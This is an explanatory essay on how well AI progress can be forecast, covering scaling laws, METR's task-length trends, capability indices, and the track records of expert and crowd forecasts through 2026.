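The steadiest trends in AI are in its inputs, such as computing power and money. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán of the research group Epoch AI, 2024) found that computing power had grown at that rate since 2010. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Companies plan these inputs years in advance, which helps keep their growth steady. But at that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $8 billion in five years and over $600 billion in ten, so the growth in spending has to slow at some point.

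The next link is training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the piece that actually follows. Scaling laws describe how loss falls with more resources. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one to more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

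N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable settings, and D is the number of pieces of text the model learns from. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the loss is 1.94. Making both ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing power and reduces the loss to 1.81.

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the same opening words can continue in many ways. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and estimated the limit at 1.82. Formulas that fit the observed models almost equally well can therefore give different limits.

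The best-known example of such a forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers very accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was conditional on OpenAI training the model in a certain way, and it did not cover when anyone would build such a model or what the model would be able to do.

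### Why test scores are less regular

Loss can fall steadily while particular skills jump suddenly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) drew attention to this in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion, 80%. Researchers use the term "emergent abilities" for skills that are missing in smaller models and appear in larger ones.

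Some of these jumps come from how researchers mark answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing marking can make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

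Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The probability a model gives to the correct option tends to rise smoothly as models grow. But the answer is marked right only if the correct option gets a higher probability than each wrong one, and the wrong options' probabilities change too. In this invented example, each model is ten times as large as the one before. The probabilities don't add up to 100% because the model also gives some probability to words that are not among the options.

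| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | Right |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | Wrong |
| 3 | 8% | 6% | Right |
| 4 | 16% | 18% | Wrong |

The probability of the correct option doubles every time, but the mark goes up and down. To forecast the mark, we also have to forecast how much probability the model will give to one particular wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve tests and found that the link with computing power weakened at each step in calculating the final mark from the probability of the correct option.

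This is a practical ceiling, since a forecaster can look at the probabilities instead of the marks. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4 and predicted its pass rate on a set of programming problems fairly well. The method often fails elsewhere. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected earlier results and found that scores followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases.

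### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

Most tests also have a maximum score, so any trend in them must end within a few years. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which has no built-in maximum.

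METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each system, METR fits a curve of the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(T)

Here p is the chance of success and T is the time the task takes a person. The parameter a is higher for more capable systems, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's score is the T at which p is 50%. METR calls this score a "time horizon", but it measures how hard a task is, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

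A model that scores two hours succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates from the early data that AI would take another 14 months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length.

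Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks the best systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the same idea to a separate set of tasks. On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information for its doubling time.

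| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR's larger task set, from 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 7 times |
| METR's larger task set, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| WeirdML, June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) | 6 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Progress has clearly been faster since 2023 than over the whole period, but part of the difference between the rows comes from the choice of tasks. With its old task set, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

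The scores themselves are even less certain. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The task set had too few tasks that the newest systems could not do, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, with the times for the other 26 only estimated. In a March note, METR (2026) listed the small number of tasks as a source of error, often by a factor of two in either direction.

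The doubling time is more robust than the scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while the scores could shift by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the scores double and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the errors were different for long and short tasks, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

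Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem when they let a task's difficulty rise in any pattern with the time it takes people, instead of assuming a straight line. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Nobody knows whether tasks that take weeks or months contain another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. Either could make the trend seem to break without any change in the pace of research.

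### How the doubling time moves the date

Faisal reports that the best systems of late 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is 40 hours, the trend would reach a working month (167 hours) after log₂(167/40) = 2.1 more doublings and a working year (2,000 hours) after 5.6. The table shows when that would happen, starting from 20 November 2026.

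| Doubling time | A working month | A working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 4.8 months | September 2027 | February 2029 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |

The dates for a working month are nine months apart, and those for a working year are almost two years apart. The gap grows because an error in the rate matters more the further we extend the trend, which is the t²/m problem again. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true figure today were 20 hours, every date in a row would move back by one doubling time.

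The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the trend reaches a working year after 16 months instead of 20. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, which is impossible for any real quantity. But the two curves are nearly the same over the first two or three doublings, and the data are too noisy to tell them apart.

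### Other ways to measure ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests to estimate each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty. It can do this because different systems have taken overlapping sets of tests. A new, harder test can therefore replace one that has become too easy. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index has no everyday unit. A ten-point gain doesn't correspond to anything like "an hour of work", and whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends partly on how the index spaces its points.

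The index supports the view that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up* (2025) that the index had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before.

The pace of progress may have increased a second time. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes METR's analysis of AECI, the version of the index that Anthropic uses for its own models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that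 METR had found most informative.

These measures rely mainly on tasks with a checkable answer. Research also requires judging which experiments are worth doing, and models are still worse at this than people. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, has driven models' gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method is harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

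Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five points, so the gap between the model and the researchers is probably real. But these tests compare models only with expert opinion, and the experts could be wrong about which ideas are good.

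### Does real work follow the same trend?

The record is shortest for the last link in the chain, how useful AI is to the people who work with it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam converted Epoch's index into METR-style task lengths at 80% success. For the same models, these were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in real research work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best systems on 1 September 2026, the benchmark trend implied a task length of almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes.

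METR had given reasons to expect a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. AI does worse on messier work, and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The people METR timed were also new to each problem. If they took four times as long as an employee who knew the code, that alone would explain a factor of four in the gap.

Naam's method accounts for some of the rest. The conversion from the index to task lengths is an extrapolation, and nobody could fulfil some of the real requests. If 15% of requests are impossible, a system has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The measured task length at that success rate would be very short even for an excellent system.

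Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. A constant gap would not prevent forecasting, because the two lines would rise together, but if the gap keeps growing, benchmarks will be a poor guide to AI's effects on work. The claim rests on only four months of data from one company.

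### What breaks a trend

Farmer and Lafond's data include several technologies whose trends changed abruptly. The forecast errors they measured include these breaks, which they did not try to predict, so error bars based on past forecasts already allow for some surprises. A forecaster can therefore correctly estimate how often trends break without being able to predict any particular break.

Breaks in the measurements are the easiest to foresee. In January 2026, METR estimated that Opus 4.5, released the previous November, had a time horizon of 320 minutes and that time horizons were doubling every 131 days. At that rate, the best systems would pass 16 hours after another 1.6 doublings, around June. On 8 May, within a couple of months of that projected date, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

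Limits on power and chips are also fairly easy to foresee, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that these limits would still allow a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. If growth in computing power then slowed from 4.5 times a year to 2 times a year, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years instead of 3.1. A war or a sudden export ban could make the slowdown come earlier, and forecasters could not predict that from construction plans.

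New methods are much harder to anticipate. The faster progress since 2024 coincides roughly with the spread of reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024, some months after Epoch's estimated turning point, so reasoning models may not fully explain the faster progress. The earlier trend gave no indication that these models were coming or how large their effect would be, though some researchers were already working on the method and knew more than anyone could infer from the trend.

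Such a break takes time to detect. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four. After six months, scores are only 1.6 times as high as the old trend predicted, which is within METR's usual error of a factor of two. After a year, they are 2.4 times as high. Errors that affect all systems equally would not hide the change, but a forecaster could easily extend the wrong line for most of a year.

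AI that does AI research is a break from the trend that people expected long before it began. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. Nobody could say when the break would start or how strong it would be, and its strength is still uncertain. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but EconoTimes notes that METR cited no decisive evidence.

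Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three steps: better AI does more research work, the extra work increases total research progress, and that progress produces better AI. The second step could fail if experiments need computing power that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't replace. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed without an obvious bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views of this limit, but that the limit could still matter later.

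Whether progress levels off or keeps accelerating depends on the strength of the whole loop. Suppose that, with a fixed amount of computing power, each round of improvement makes possible another round 0.8 times as large. The total then never exceeds five times the first round (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5). If each round is 1.2 times as large as the last, the tenth is about five times the size of the first, and progress keeps accelerating. An estimate that the recent speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times is far too rough to tell which case applies.

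## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

People were predicting human-level AI decades before they could extrapolate from scaling laws or from trends in the length of tasks AI can complete. Since 2022, researchers have also collected forecasts on questions with clear answers and deadlines, and some of those deadlines have passed. The direction of the errors gives some evidence about their cause. Errors in both directions are harder for a forecaster to correct than errors that are consistently in one direction.

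### Early predictions and surveys

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when machines would match human mental abilities. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The 62 expert predictions often differed by fifty years, and 34% of them put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

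Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They put more weight on the lack of feedback, since someone who expects AI in 20 years can't check the forecast the next day, as a weather forecaster can. They added that people are fairly good at forecasting "grind", or steady work and spending, but much worse at forecasting new insights.

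A forecast that resembles failed predictions isn't necessarily wrong. A prediction in 1970 that AI was 20 years away was wrong, but the same prediction made in 2012 gives a date of 2032 and may yet be right. The wide spread of predicted dates is stronger evidence of error, because dates fifty years apart can't all be close to the truth. It shows that many forecasters were wrong, but not that the date was impossible to predict.

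Katja Grace and colleagues later surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The wording of the question mattered even more than the year. When the 2023 survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is almost the same question, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Randomness in AI development can't explain a 69-year gap between answers from the same survey, so much of this error comes from how people answer.

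### Forecasts from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a fairer test because its questions were precise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

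| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. But the outcomes were related, because one improvement in language models can raise scores on many tests. If they had been as closely related as possible, the chance of all four would have been the same as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The four misses therefore count against the superforecasters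 much less than four separate failures would, and perhaps little more than one large miss would.

The same groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Correcting for a tendency to underestimate new technology in general would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made the hydrogen forecasts less accurate.

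Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. This result therefore doesn't show that the trend rule would have predicted AI's test scores.

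### One year ahead

In another test, which covered a single year, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
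| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Five outcomes were above the forecast and two were below. Seven tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so the directions alone are no evidence of bias. The sizes of the errors can be divided in a similar way:

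mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

On the four tests scored in percentages, the outcomes differed from the forecasts by −7.1, +20, +12.6 and +0.7 points, an average of +6.6. The mean squared error was 152, of which 43 came from that average difference and 109 from scatter around it. With only four tests, chance typically moves the average by about 6 points, so the forecasters may have had no overall bias.

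The errors may have been avoidable despite the scatter. Epoch AI read some participants' explanations of their Cybench forecasts. Some had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey used old data. It gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, calculated with OpenAI's August 2024 revenue, and the median forecast was 3.4 times that. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there would have given $21.8 billion. Correcting the starting figure would therefore have removed about half of the error, measured as a ratio. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected.

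Participants also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk of models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

These forecasters were unusual. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The group's makeup, the shorter horizon, or both may explain why they predicted test scores better than the 2022 forecasters did. Within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

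### Long-range forecasts that AI has already passed

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts come from universities, companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). AI quickly matched or approached several of the panel's median forecasts.

| Measure | Median expert forecast | What happened |
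|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 87% in 2026, on a corrected version |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The first two results are less clear than they look. The programming score appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, where a reader noted in a comment that it came from 15 problems, of which the model solved five. On a test that short, luck typically moves the score of a model that can solve a third of such problems by 12 percentage points.

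The FrontierMath score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). By then, Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of the problems, which raised every model's score, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The experts had forecast scores on the uncorrected test, so some of their apparent error came from faults in the test.

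The task-length forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows a more avoidable mistake, because public evidence already supported a higher forecast. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Reaching the forecast of 3.4 hours by 31 December would take 1.2 doublings in 255 days, or one every 7.1 months, which is almost exactly METR's original estimate of the trend. But in January METR had published a newer doubling time of 131 days, which would have given 5.8 hours. METR measured both rates at 50% success, so this calculation assumes that task length at 80% success, the measure used in the forecast, grows equally fast.

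Early results also lean towards underestimates because forecasts that were too low can be identified sooner than forecasts that were too high. A test score can pass a forecast for 2030 in 2026, but nobody can show that a forecast for 2030 was too high until 2030. The same applies to questions that ask for a date, such as the year of AI's first Olympiad gold. Suppose forecasters give each of ten milestones a 20% chance of happening within three years, and two of them happen. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looks only at those two will conclude that the forecasters were too cautious. The survey for 2025 avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline.

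### What was knowable about the mathematics prize?

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a year later.

However, LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. His forecast should score excellently even though AI solved the problem in 2026. The rule may also have lowered some of the experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030, so those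 forecasts may understate what the experts thought AI could do.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the experts' median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Many experts with low forecasts either didn't mention this statement or dismissed it as company publicity. The statement was a useful clue, even though another company published first. A forecaster could therefore have used public information to justify a probability well above 20%, but probably not one close to 100%, because company leaders often promise too much.

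Other forecasters were also cautious. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required the AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of success before 2030.

### How forecasts for 2026 are doing

The 2025 survey's organisers repeated it with AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but most answers won't be final until the year ends. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, expected the best AI systems to complete 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year. By early March, her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

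Her forecast for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been more accurate so far. She expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of December. At a steady pace, it would have reached between 164 and 165 by mid-September. The actual top score at that point was 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026).

Cotra also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave each easier task about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and each harder one about 20%. At those odds, we would expect AI to manage five of the ten tasks by then (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). She reviewed the tasks on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had clearly done two, solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad and playing a Pokémon game about as well as a typical ten-year-old. It could probably also make a simple visual novel that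 people would buy.

It was unclear whether AI had completed a fourth task, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI had found proofs of open problems, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. Nobody had found a wedding planned entirely by AI. Three or four tasks by mid-August is close to the expected pace for five by December, but Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. There are too few tasks to settle whether progress was faster than she predicted, and she had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

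### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, made enough specific predictions for its writers to compare its pace with that of actual events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places 12 months after publication would take about 18 and a half months. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted, with the best score rising from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of to 85%.

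The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. The graders averaged within each category first so that these seven would not dominate. Counting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the update also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores. It listed several wrong predictions. China's government had not merged the country's main AI projects, and leading American companies had not secured their systems as well as the scenario predicted.

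The writers were grading their own work, but people who doubted the scenario have also been impressed by it. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the writers' models before publication and expected slower progress. A year later, one of those forecasters wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. None of these grades tests the scenario's central claim that AI will automate coding and then advance to superintelligence within about a year.

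Famous forecasts are also a poor sample, since people remember the ones that were spectacularly right or wrong. The State of AI Report avoids this by grading every prediction it publishes. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. But we can learn little about skill from the 48% success rate without knowing how likely the predictions were, since long shots are harder to get right than near-certainties.

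### Bias or a changing pace?

A well-calibrated forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision. Anyone who expects to raise a forecast from 30% to 40% next month should raise it today. A long series of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests a bias that the forecaster could correct.

AI forecasters have moved their dates for human-level AI both earlier and later in recent years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks these published dates. In 2023 and 2024, the forecasters it tracks mostly moved their dates earlier. In 2025, all but one of those who changed their dates moved them later, and between January and April 2026, everyone who made a change moved to an earlier date. The *AI 2027* team's dates followed the same pattern. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its members shortened their estimates of METR's doubling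 time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months after progress in coding exceeded their expectations.

Cotra's forecasts of test scores for 2025 were also somewhat too high, while her software forecasts for 2026 were too low. Lowering all her 2026 forecasts to correct for the 2025 errors would have made her software forecasts even worse.

These reversals are consistent with a pace of progress that itself changes unexpectedly. Such a change makes many forecasts wrong in the same direction at once, even if the forecasters have no lasting bias. People inside AI companies may see the change coming, so it is not necessarily a matter of chance. Other errors were clearly avoidable, such as using METR's old doubling time after it had published a new one. Forecasters therefore have not yet reached even their practical ceiling, so we can't use their record to work out where a hard ceiling might be.

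### Why forecasters still disagree

Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For example, if one expert expects human-level AI in 2030 and another in 2050, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, their own uncertainty and their disagreement each contribute a variance of 100. The combined standard deviation is then √200, or about 14 years. It would fall to 10 years if both experts came to expect 2040.

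When experts disagree about AI progress, at least one of them is missing information or using a worse model, so at least one of their forecasts can be improved. Their disagreement does not measure how much AI progress depends on chance. Two people can agree that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even though neither can predict the toss.

Forecasters still disagreed widely in November 2026. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence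 explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

LEAP's experts had given a median date of 2050 that spring, before most of the year's mathematical results. They were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and their date assumes that this happens before 2100. The three dates therefore differ partly because their definitions differ.

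Patel's main reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. How far this should move a forecast depends on how much more likely that progress was if human-level AI is close than if it is far away. For someone who gave a 20% chance to human-level AI by 2030, the chance rises to 56% if the mathematical results were five times as likely in a world where it arrives by then as in one where it doesn't, but only to 27% if they were 1.5 times as likely. Two people can therefore agree about what AI has done in mathematics and still draw very different conclusions. Epoch AI describes a similar disagreement over test scores, in which Erdil expects human-level AI much later than some other forecasters do, partly because Erdil considers the scores a weaker sign of progress towards it.

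## Can AI's effects on work and society be forecast?

Even if we knew when human-level AI would arrive, we would not know how many people would then lose their jobs or how voters would react. Those outcomes depend on how societies change. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), a research group called the Forecasting Collaborative tested how well social scientists predict such changes.

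### A test with twelve social trends

The group ran two tournaments during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first, 86 teams of researchers received monthly US data from January 2017 to March 2020 on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast and gave a figure for every month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams, some of them new, used data up to September 2020 to forecast November 2020 to April 2021.

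The organisers scored each team by dividing its average forecast error by the average monthly change in the earlier data, so lower scores are better. If life satisfaction moves by 0.1 points a month on average and a team's forecasts miss by an average of 0.3 points, the team scores 3. The organisers compared the teams with 802 members of the public, who saw the same data, and with three simple rules based on the past average, a random walk and a straight-line trend.

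The social scientists beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. On eight measures, they did no better than the public. In the second tournament, the straight-line trend had about half the social scientists' error on political polarisation.

Some of the error came from missing information. Most teams started their forecasts close to the last figures they had seen, just before the pandemic changed many of the trends. For the months from November 2020 to April 2021, teams that entered both tournaments had error scores of 2.54 for their May forecasts and 1.99 for their October forecasts. Six more months of data therefore reduced the error by about 22%.

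About half the teams relied on theory or intuition rather than a data model, and in the first tournament their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams that modelled the past data did better, and simple models beat complex ones. Teams were also more accurate if a member had published research on the subject or had entered forecasting tournaments before, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Not counting differences between the 12 measures, all these traits together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

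Straight-line forecasts were often as accurate as the experts' forecasts, so most experts fell short of even the practical ceiling. The test covered only one year, but it is relevant to AI because that year was so unusual. Anyone forecasting AI's effects must also predict how people will respond to something missing from most of the historical data.

### From ability to effect

An AI system's abilities affect employment only after employers adopt the system and reorganise work around it. The savings may or may not reach customers as lower prices, and laws or public opposition can slow the process at any point.

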